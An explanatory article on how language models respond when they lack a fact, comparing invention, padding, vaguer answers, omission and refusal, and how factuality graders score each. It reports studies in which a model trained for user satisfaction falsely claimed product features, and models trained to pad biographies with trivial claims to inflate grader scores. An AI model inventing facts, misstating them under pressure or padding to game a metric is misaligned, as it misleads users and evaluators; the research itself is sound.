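# Invention, padding and honest omission in factual text written by language models

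## What a model can do when it lacks a fact

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns grammar and facts. It learns frequently repeated facts well, but rare ones patchily or not at all. When a user asks for a fact the model lacks, it still produces text. Researchers have mostly studied one outcome, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, which they call a hallucination. Other outcomes are possible, and a reader can't always tell from the reply which one has occurred.

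### One request, six replies

The following example is constructed, and the engineer in it never existed. A user asks a model for a short biography of Otto Brennike with five items: date of birth, birthplace, education, main work and date of death. The model has good grounds for three of them. Brennike came from Odense, studied at the polytechnic in Copenhagen and designed the lock gates at Vestersund. For the two dates it has grounds only for the decades. Suppose that every reply except the refusal opens with a sentence giving the three solid facts. What comes after that sentence varies:

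- Invention: "Born on 14 March 1874, he died on 2 November 1951."
- Padding: "He worked in a period of rapid industrial change. Waterways mattered greatly to trade at the time."
- Vaguer answer: "His life ran from the 1870s to the 1950s."
- Silent omission: nothing at all; the biography simply stops.
- Marked gap: "I do not know his exact dates of birth and death."
- Refusal: "I'm sorry, I don't know enough about Otto Brennike to write a biography."

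Invention, also called confabulation, is stating a specific detail as fact without an adequate basis for it. A date given this way is an invention even if it turns out to be right. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise ties confabulation to answering without sufficient knowledge, though some definitions also require the answer to be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and getting three different dates, all wrong.

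Padding is true or harmless text that adds nothing the reader asked for, and so hides how little the reply has answered. Both padding sentences above may well be true, but neither is about Brennike. The nearest established category is probably "empty rhetoric", which *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines as fluent, superficially persuasive text without substance. Its example is a sales line about a red car's style, charm and adventure.

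The vaguer answer leaves out the details the model is unsure of and keeps the rest. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use Einstein's birth as an example: if a model's repeated answers disagree on the day and month but all fall in 1879, it should give only the year. They score a correct answer that narrows a date to a window of *w* years as log(1000/*w*) divided by log(1000 × 365), so a millennium scores 0, a decade about 0.36, a year about 0.54 and the exact day 1. Brennike's decades would therefore score about a third as much as his exact dates. A blank scores 0 and any wrong answer scores −1, however precise or vague, so inventing a date risks losing a full point.

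Silent omission means leaving out a detail without saying so. Developers and researchers sometimes ask for this. The biography prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instructs the model to leave out details it is not confident of and to "not pad with guesses" (padding there means invention), but does not instruct it to mention what it left out. Training data can also teach a model to omit details silently. For *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers took biographies that a model had written, deleted the statements that failed a check, and had a second model merge the rest into smooth text for further training. They substituted an apology, similar to the refusal above, only when no statement survived. The resulting training data contains refusals and short, smooth biographies, but hardly any biographies that say a detail is missing.

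An omission is honest when the reader can see that a detail is missing, as with an empty field in a form or the marked gap. With the marked gap, the model also states outright that it does not know, so this is an abstention too, though it covers a single item and the refusal covers the whole request. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer, including refusals because a request is dangerous or because the question has no answer. The paper also recognises partial abstention, in which the model declines and then offers a guess anyway. The Brennike case involves only a lack of knowledge.

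### From a reply to a score

To compare many replies, researchers turn them into numbers. For a long answer, they usually start by splitting it into claims, single statements that someone can check. "Brennike came from Odense and studied in Copenhagen" contains two claims. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else online, extracted 150 claims automatically and labelled each one true or false by hand. The person or model that assigns the labels is the grader. Because hand labelling is slow, the grader is now very often another language model following written instructions, called a language-model judge.

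Short questions are simpler to grade, since the grader can compare the reply with a reference answer fixed in advance. SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 such questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is still widely used. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A question was included only if two people independently arrived at the same reference answer. A judge compares the model's reply with the reference and gives it one of three grades. A reply is "correct" if it fully contains the reference and contradicts no part of it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference at all, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two, though they say they made no formal study of the judge's accuracy.

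The rubric determines how a vague or hedged answer is scored. SimpleQA's rubric has no suitable category for an answer that is true but less specific than the reference. Read literally, it counts a bare year as not attempted when the reference gives month and year, because the year contradicts nothing. Yet when Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, the judge marked some answers incorrect that were merely incomplete, such as a year without its month. Ellinger and Groh count such answers as correct. The judge's instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) treat an expression of high uncertainty as an abstention, so a wrong answer that expresses enough doubt could count as an abstention there and as incorrect in SimpleQA.

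Rubrics for long answers are even more lenient about missing facts. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) includes a five-point scale for comparing a generated biography with its subject's Wikipedia article. The top mark allows missing minor details but no factual errors. If the judge considers Brennike's dates minor, inventing them loses marks, but silently omitting them earns full marks, and padding most likely does too.

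Much of the research also relies on a model's confidence, the probability it in effect assigns to its answer being correct. Wei and colleagues measured this by asking models to state a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came back. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 consistently stated more confidence than their results justified.

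Researchers also usually judge whether a model has "good grounds" by its confidence. Ellinger and Groh, for instance, sample 20 replies and accept the most precise value that at least 16 of them support. The test is workable, but they acknowledge that a model can repeat a false association very consistently.

Changing what a model does often involves reinforcement learning. A training program has the model produce many answers, scores each by a rule called the reward, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines methods including TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

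### Lies and inherited errors

A false birth date in a biography need not be an invention. It could be a lie, which means asserting something that one represents as false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test for lies by putting a question to a model twice over. One version comes inside a task that creates an incentive to misstate the fact. The other is neutral, and they repeat it three times to find out what answer the model gives when nothing pushes it. A lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts a stable neutral answer. Where the neutral answers clash, or show no knowledge, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and do not count a lie. That is where Brennike's birthday belongs: ask three times and, as with Kalai's, three dates may come back. (Lying also requires an intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues write into their scenarios and do not check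 case by case.)

Liang and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3-8b, as an assistant in a simulated shop and varied the information it had about a feature the customer wanted. After reinforcement learning aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of cases where it had no information about the feature, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where its information ruled the feature out, up from 11.8%. The first kind of claim is an invention and the second is much closer to a lie, but the customer reads the same sentence in both cases.

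A model can also repeat errors from its sources. Suppose an early obituary misprinted Brennike's birth year as 1847 and every later page copied it. A model trained on those pages would give 1847 each time, and it would have a basis for the answer, though a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't count such errors as confabulation. They use the term for arbitrary answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets off the random choices in generating text. When asked repeatedly which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model of theirs sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Repeated sampling can expose answers that vary in this way, and "I don't know" would be the right replacement for them. Neither helps much with the misprint, which needs a better source.

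### Two things called coverage

When a model may abstain, we need to measure how often it does, but the usual term, coverage, is ambiguous. In most work on abstention, coverage means the fraction of questions that the model answers, correctly or not. Zhang and colleagues use it this way and pair it with risk, the share of wrong answers among those given. In work on long answers, coverage more naturally means how many of the facts the reader wanted are there and correct. Attempt rate is a clearer name for the fraction answered, and it leaves "coverage of facts" for the other quantity.

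A model can attempt fewer questions without getting fewer right. Suppose it answers all of 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. If it instead abstains on 30 of the 40 it would have got wrong, its attempt rate drops to 70%, but its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, stays at 60%. Its risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, falls from 40% to about 14%. If it abstained on 30 questions at random, the attempt rate would also be 70%, but it would lose around 18 right answers along with 12 wrong ones, and the risk would stay at about 40%.

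No single figure is therefore enough to judge a model. Zhang and colleagues imagine a cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all questions, the cautious model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the other answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly.

Measurements show something like the favourable case. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.80% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, so by subtraction Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%. However, these are two different models, and they may not have got the same entities right.

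A comparison within one model is more informative. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA without mentioning scoring, and it answered 36.8% of the questions, getting 16.0% of all questions right and 20.8% wrong. When told to guess and that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered 98.5%, with 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining more often therefore lowered its correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its errors by about 56, which is a very good tradeoff for most purposes. Anthropic reported a change in the opposite direction in September 2026. Without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

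The attempt rate is not very informative for long answers, because every biography of Brennike except the refusal counts as an attempt. Researchers more often report precision, the share of the claims in an answer that the evidence supports. Precision can rise even as the number of supported claims falls. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, biographies by Mistral-7B averaged 63.1 claims with 29.6% supported before the extra training, and 10.5 claims with 76.6% supported after the most successful version of it. Multiplying these averages gives a crude estimate of about 19 supported claims per biography before and 8 after. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers deliberately kept the training texts short. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures coverage, by checking answers against a list of facts weighted by importance. On one of its test sets, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest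 precision of the models compared and the highest coverage.

The two measures can also be calculated for Brennike, assuming that both invented dates are wrong, that only a full date counts as supplied, and that the grader accepts the two padding sentences as true claims.

| Reply | Precision | Coverage of facts | Can the reader see what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 3 of 5 claims | 3 of 5 | No |
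| Padding | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | No |
| Vaguer answer | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5, plus two decades | Yes, from the wording |
| Silent omission | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | No |
| Marked gap | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Refusal | No claims to check | 0 of 5 | Yes |

Precision detects invention, and coverage of facts detects refusal. Padding, silently omitting the dates, and stating that they are missing all score 100% on precision and 60% on coverage, so a developer who selected models on these two numbers would have no reason to prefer the one that admits the gap.

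## Invented detail and how graders detect it

The scores for the Brennike replies depended on someone knowing that both invented dates were wrong. A real grader often has only the reply and a search engine, and cannot see what the model learned in training. Graders therefore look for signs of invention, such as falsehood, missing evidence, or answers that change when someone asks again. Each sign corresponds to a different definition of invention, and some ordinary sentences count as invention under one definition but not another.

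### Rival definitions

A detail is invented if it lacks an adequate basis, meaning that nothing in the prompt or the training data makes it much more likely than its alternatives. Nobody can observe a basis directly, so researchers have mostly defined the problem by something easier to check.

The simplest substitute definition is false output. Another is output that a source does not support, which suits tasks like summarising, where the source is a document in the prompt. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source does not mention and which may be true. If a document says that Einstein was born in Ulm and does not name his mother, a summary that says he was born in Berlin contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds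 his mother's name contains an extrinsic one.

When a user asks for a biography and supplies no document, the source is less clear. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes treating the user's input and the training data together as the source, and reserves "factuality" for agreement with established knowledge. An out-of-date answer can then be unfactual without being a hallucination, if the training data supported it. This definition comes close to requiring an adequate basis, but outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data to check for one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that every definition has to specify a reference world that settles what is true, the parts of it that the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts. For example, the obituary misprints Brennike's birth year as 1847, so a grader who trusts it will mark 1847 right, while one who trusts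 the parish register will mark it wrong. A grader who consults both needs a rule for choosing between them.

Graders can also look for arbitrary answers. Farquhar and colleagues require a confabulation to be both arbitrary and wrong. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, drop the requirement that it be wrong. They put multiple-choice questions to a model in several equivalent forms, for instance with the options in a different order, and calculate the probability that two randomly chosen forms get the same answer. If this probability is below 0.8, they classify the answer as randomness, even if the model answered the standard form of the question correctly.

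This changes the results considerably. On Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge, the overall accuracy of the models barely moved between forms, yet over half of the questions got different answers from the same model depending on the form. Accuracy on Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, was around 25–30%, but the models were right consistently on only 15–20% of questions. (Many of these were older open models, such as Pythia and Llama 2.)

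The table applies the four definitions to four statements about Brennike.

| Statement | False? | Unsupported by a source? | Arbitrary? | No adequate basis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guessed birth date that happens to be right | No | No, if the source gives the date | Yes | Yes |
| The misprinted birth year, given every time | Yes | Depends on the source | No | No |
| "He moved to Copenhagen as a young man", inferred from his studies there | Probably not | Yes, if no source mentions a move | Probably not | Depends on the strength of the inference |
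| A true detail that the model learned from a page since deleted | No | Yes | No | No |

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Ganesh and colleagues about lucky guesses. A correct guess is good enough for a reader who only wants the date, but one who wants to know whether to trust the model should side with Ganesh and colleagues, because the model might have given a wrong date just as confidently if the prompt had been slightly different.

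Inferences are harder to classify, because whether the evidence for them is "adequate" is a matter of degree. Someone from Odense who studied in Copenhagen very probably moved there. The claim that he moved because Odense had no engineering school is much less certain, but a model can write both sentences in the same tone. No definition says exactly when an inference becomes an invention. A writer can avoid the problem by adding "presumably", which stops presenting the inference as fact.

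Arbitrariness is also only a rough guide to whether a model has a basis for its answer. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned a fact and still have difficulty producing it, so its answers vary even though it has a basis for them. Presumably, a model with no information about a date can also keep giving the same plausible one.

### Reference answers and repeated samples

Comparing a reply with a reference answer can detect an error but can't show whether the model invented it. A wrong date fails whether the model made it up or copied a misprint, and a lucky guess passes. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) graded short answers by exact match against a list of accepted ones. They note that a correct answer can fail because the list lacks it, so they had people review a sample of the grades. The bigger limitation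 is that someone must decide on the reference answer in advance, which is practical for a quiz question but not for every sentence a model might put in a biography.

Repeated sampling needs no answer key. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, has three steps. First, the model answers the same question several times (ten, in their experiments with short answers), with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Next, a language model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. Finally, a formula measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

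SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. If the model's own probabilities are unavailable, p(c) can be estimated as the share of samples in group c. Suppose a model gives Brennike's birth date ten times. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 1.03 if they split five, three and two among three dates, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ. A system can flag or withhold an answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

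A biography needs an extra step, because if the model rewrote a sentence, the new one might cover Brennike's family instead of his education, and that difference would not show that the model lacked the facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model turn each claim into questions to which the claim could be the answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, calculated the entropy of these together with the original claim, and averaged over the questions.

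AUROC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Across 30 combinations of test and model, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats two phrasings of one answer as a disagreement, averaged 0.691. The models were of the Llama 2 generation, so the figures are dated, but the method remains a standard point of comparison.

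The sorting step can wrongly put compatible answers in separate groups. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The method separated these answers and reported a confabulation.

Consistent errors are a more serious problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, depending on the model and test, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. Much of this gap follows from the definition, since semantic entropy looks for disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors show none. But methods that don't depend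 on repeated samples, including classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, also did worse on these errors.

Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

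A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. They trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer, and combining this with the original classifier improved detection. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) takes the simpler approach of calculating the entropy over answers pooled from several models. Neither method would help much with the misprinted obituary if every model had trained on copies of it.

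### Checking claims one by one

Claim checking compares the text with outside evidence, so it can catch a consistent error. Take the sentence "He studied at the polytechnic in Copenhagen and later designed the lock gates at Vestersund, his finest work." A grader proceeds in four steps:

1. Extraction: split the sentence into separate claims, one about his studies and one about the lock gates. "His finest work" is an opinion, and a careful grader leaves it out.
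2. Rewriting: make each claim understandable on its own, here by replacing "he" with "the engineer Otto Brennike".
3. Retrieval: look for evidence about each claim in an encyclopedia or through a search engine.
4. Verdict: decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open.

The first two steps can decide the result. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If a grader extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may turn up his opposition to regulating AI or healthcare, and the claim looks false. To test for lost context, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for each version separately, and check whether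 the verdicts differ.

Verdicts can mislead even when they match. A poor extractor might reduce a sentence describing Stephen Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". The grader could then search for that claim, find a building architect named John Miller, and mark it as supported.

Graders also have no fixed point at which to stop splitting text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags yields one claim per state, but an extractor could keep splitting until it reached "California exists". Every claim normally counts equally, so the way a grader splits the text changes the score. Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, Claimify, doesn't aim for the smallest possible claims, and it discards any sentence that remains ambiguous in context.

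*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the general procedure of splitting a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checking them against a chosen source. Researchers had often graded whole sentences, but 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The score measures support in the chosen source, here Wikipedia, rather than truth in general. In biographies of 183 people, human graders found support for 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The score excludes replies in which the model abstained and does not reflect missing facts.

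Because human grading cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true or false. Their reported error rate of below 2% is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Random verdicts would have given InstructGPT a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score, despite being wrong on about half of the facts.

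SAFE, a method from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that graders could check subjects other than biographies. It also added a step to resolve the pronouns that FActScore's extractor had left in claims, and a check that each claim is relevant. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) criticises SAFE's cost, since a long reply may contain hundreds of claims and each goes through rewriting, a relevance check, repeated searches and a verdict.

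*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The earlier graders FActScore and SAFE break down everything, including opinions and statements such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Each extracted claim is then used as the search query. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster successor, but researchers still use the original. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies it with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

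### Turning verdicts into a score

Let T be the number of claims extracted from a reply and S the number that the evidence supports. Precision is

P = S/T

Precision alone favours very short replies, so SAFE and VeriScore combine it with a form of recall:

R = min(1, S/K)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the replies of all the models they compared, which was 26 for biographies. The final score, F1 at K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

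F1 = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

A biography with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 15/26 or 0.58, and an F1 of 0.65. This kind of recall counts any supported claim, whether or not the reader wanted it, so it doesn't measure coverage of facts, and empty but true claims can raise it.

While S is below K, the formula simplifies to F1 = 2S/(T + K), so one more claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current F1. For the biography above, even a detail with only a 35% chance of being supported would raise the expected score. F1 at K therefore discourages wild invention but not moderately poor guesses.

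Scores also depend on how K is chosen. Song and colleagues use the median number of extracted claims, whereas *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. The second is normally lower, which makes full recall easier to reach. K also depends on which models are compared, and adding several long-winded ones would raise it. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the metric has the same name.

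### Unsupported claims that may be true

These formulas depend on S, and a claim can be left out of S without being false. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The evidence supported 176 (55%), contradicted 9 (2.8%) and was inconclusive for 135 (42%). Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". In this sample, only about 6% of the unsupported claims had evidence against them. Some of the rest may well have been inventions, but the search results could not show that.

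Contradiction was more common among the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts that Min and colleagues examined, perhaps because simple biographical facts are easier to check. For 43% of them, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. The graders rejected another 23% because they expected Wikipedia to mention the fact if it were true, such as an actress's part in a well-known film. That reasoning is sensible when the film is famous but weak when it isn't. A further 10% were grader errors. For example, the graders rejected the claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which his Wikipedia page omitted but the newspaper's page included.

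Reasonable inferences are especially likely to fail a search-based check. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the win and the reputation, but perhaps not that the win solidified the reputation. Song and colleagues examined 40 unsupported claims from GPT-4o and found no direct evidence against them. The search results lacked either part of the claim or the connection between its parts.

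A grader that gives no credit for claims missing from its source underrates accurate text about obscure subjects. Suppose a model writes 40 claims about a famous engineer and 40 about Brennike, who is obscure, and that 36 of each are true. If the grader's source records 35 of the true claims about the engineer but only 20 of those about Brennike, measured precision will be 88% for the engineer and 50% for Brennike. Half of the Brennike biography will appear to be invented, even though it is as accurate as the engineer's.

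In Min and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became rarer in training data. Models know less about obscure people, so much of the drop is probably genuine, but less detailed Wikipedia pages could account for some of it.

### An author grades his own biography

When sources are incomplete, someone who already knows the facts can check the text. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus", with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it, and counted the incorrect facts in each reply himself. He is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm with no known namesakes, and he is not famous but is well enough documented for models to have learned something about him. He could recognise true details that no website records, and he would not be misled by a misprint in a source.

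He reports testing 29 models between April 2025 and February 2026, though his full results list 33. Thirteen of these made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro made 4 errors, Kimi K2 made 8, Grok 4 made 9 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least 10. The errors were mostly plausible. Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, several dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, and Gemini 3 Pro listed a research position at McGill when he had been at Darmstadt. Three models listed a European Research Council grant that he never received.

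Monperrus concludes that zero hallucination is achievable, and his counts do show that a model can write a biography of him without a false statement. But he didn't measure how many facts each reply supplied or divide the errors by the number of claims. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times the length of the shortest, from GPT-5-nano, which had none. One Qwen model gave no biography and replied that no widely recognised person had this name. Monperrus accepts that reply as correct but calls it a different kind of failure.

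The ranking of individual models is also unreliable, since it is based on one person and apparently one reply per model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors, but GPT-5.1, released between them, made two. Monperrus counted false statements, and that method misses lucky guesses. A model that guessed the correct year for his doctorate, 2008, would have passed. Not every error was pure invention, since one model credited him with a tool that his former students had built without him.

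Monperrus also tested whether language models could do the grading. He gave each biography to five judges, along with a list of the incorrect facts he had found across all the models, and asked which of those facts appeared in the text. A judge's precision is the share of its reported errors that he had also marked in that biography, and its recall is the share of his marked errors that it reported.

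| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The best score is impressive, but the task was much easier than detecting inventions in an unfamiliar biography. The judges had to match text against a list of known errors, and Monperrus notes that they could not find errors that were not on the list. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, had made four errors when it wrote his biography without the list.

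## Padding and how it escapes factual checks

Claim checkers look for false and unsupported statements, so they can miss padding that is true and supported. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, asked GPT-4o which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, then had it delete the most important information from its reply. The remaining text said that he was not a hereditary chief, described his resistance to American and Mexican military campaigns, and called him a symbol of defiance, but it didn't name the Apache. The researchers had the answer removed deliberately, but a model that didn't know the tribe could write a similar paragraph, and a grader checking its claims one by one would find little wrong with it.

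### What makes text padding

Whether a sentence is padding depends on what the reader asked for. A description of Geronimo's campaigns is padding if the reader asked only about his tribe, but it belongs in his biography. If the reader asks when someone was born, an answer that gives only the decade is not padding, because it rules out most dates.

Researchers have tested for padding in somewhat different ways. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a reply verbose if it could be shorter and still mean the same. That test covers repetition but not the Geronimo paragraph, where almost any cut would lose information. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compare a reply with the shortest answer that is correct, clear and sufficient. This test is closer to what a reader cares about, although it also counts a useful caveat as excess.

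Suppose a user asks when Otto Brennike was born, and the model has grounds to say only that it was in the 1870s. It could respond in at least five ways.

| Kind of padding | Example | Probable result of a claim check |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | "Brennike's date of birth is the day on which he was born." | Supported, or nothing to check |
| Trivially true claim | "Brennike was a person who had a career." | Supported |
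| True but irrelevant fact | "Hans Christian Andersen also came from Odense." | Supported, unless the grader tests relevance |
| List of candidate answers | "1873, 1874, 1876." | One of three supported, if the right year is there |
| Generality | "Engineers of his time saw great changes." | Supported, or discarded as too vague |

Padding becomes a fault of honesty, not just of style, when it makes a gap harder to see, whether or not anything in the model amounts to an intention to mislead. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the largest planet in the solar system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 all answered Jupiter and then added its size and other facts. The reader got the answer, so the additions only took extra time to read. But if a model mentions Hans Christian Andersen instead of giving Brennike's birth date, the reader may not notice that the date is missing.

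By that standard, restating the question is usually only bad style, since few people would mistake it for an answer. The same goes for trivially true claims, though they can fool an automatic grader. Irrelevant facts and generalities are more serious because they look like content, and someone skimming a full paragraph may assume the model knew its subject. A list of candidate answers is honest and useful if it admits the uncertainty, as in "1873 or 1874, I'm not sure which", but a bare list presents several guesses as one answer.

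Removing every spare word might not help readers either. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how well people judged answers written by a language model. When the model was wrong, people had an estimated 54% chance of responding correctly to medium-length answers, 31% to long ones and 25% to short ones.

### Raising the score without adding facts

Suppose a biography contains 6 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, and the grader reports precision and F1 at K, with K set to 20. The table compares two ways of changing the biography.

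| Version | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Delete the 4 unsupported claims | 6 | 6 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Add 10 trivially true claims | 16 | 20 | 80% | 0.80 |

The reader learns the same six things from all three versions, but adding ten empty sentences doubles F1, while removing every unsupported claim barely raises it. A developer who selected or trained models on this score would be rewarding padding. Precision alone is higher for the version with the deletions than for the padded one, but enough padding can still raise it close to 100%. With 70 trivial claims instead of 10, the original biography would reach 95%.

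Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that this works on real graders. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model that contains little information about most people, to write biographies made up of obvious statements. FActScore gave these a precision of 82.2%, against 54.0% for ordinary biographies by the much more capable Mistral-7B. SAFE, the grader that uses Google Search, has a relevance check, but training Mistral-7B to be uninformative still raised its score there from 61.7% for ordinary biographies to 84.8%. The check presumably let the obvious statements through because "he is a person" is about the person.

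They also tested whether padding could hide errors. They took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and added uninformative or repetitive sentences from the specially trained models. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher on FActScore than the originals.

Repetition was harder for GPT-2 to exploit than triviality. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, perhaps because repetition helps only if the model can produce at least one correct fact about the person to repeat.

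### Do models pad because they are unsure?

People often ramble when they don't know an answer. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 14 models available in 2024 and named it verbosity compensation. They chose questions with reference answers of at most three words from five datasets, and told the models to reply as concisely as possible. They counted every reply of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose.

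Every model gave verbose replies on every dataset. Llama-3-70B did so least, at 13.62% on average, and GPT-4o averaged 29.39%. (The paper's abstract reports 50.40% for "GPT-4", but that is GPT-4o's result on one dataset, about books and film scripts.) To see what the extra words were, the researchers read verbose replies that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types:

- Ambiguity: asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, a model replied "It is very large".
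- Repeating the question: asked which of two plant genera has more species, a model replied "Pistacia has more species" instead of just giving a name, and it was the wrong genus.
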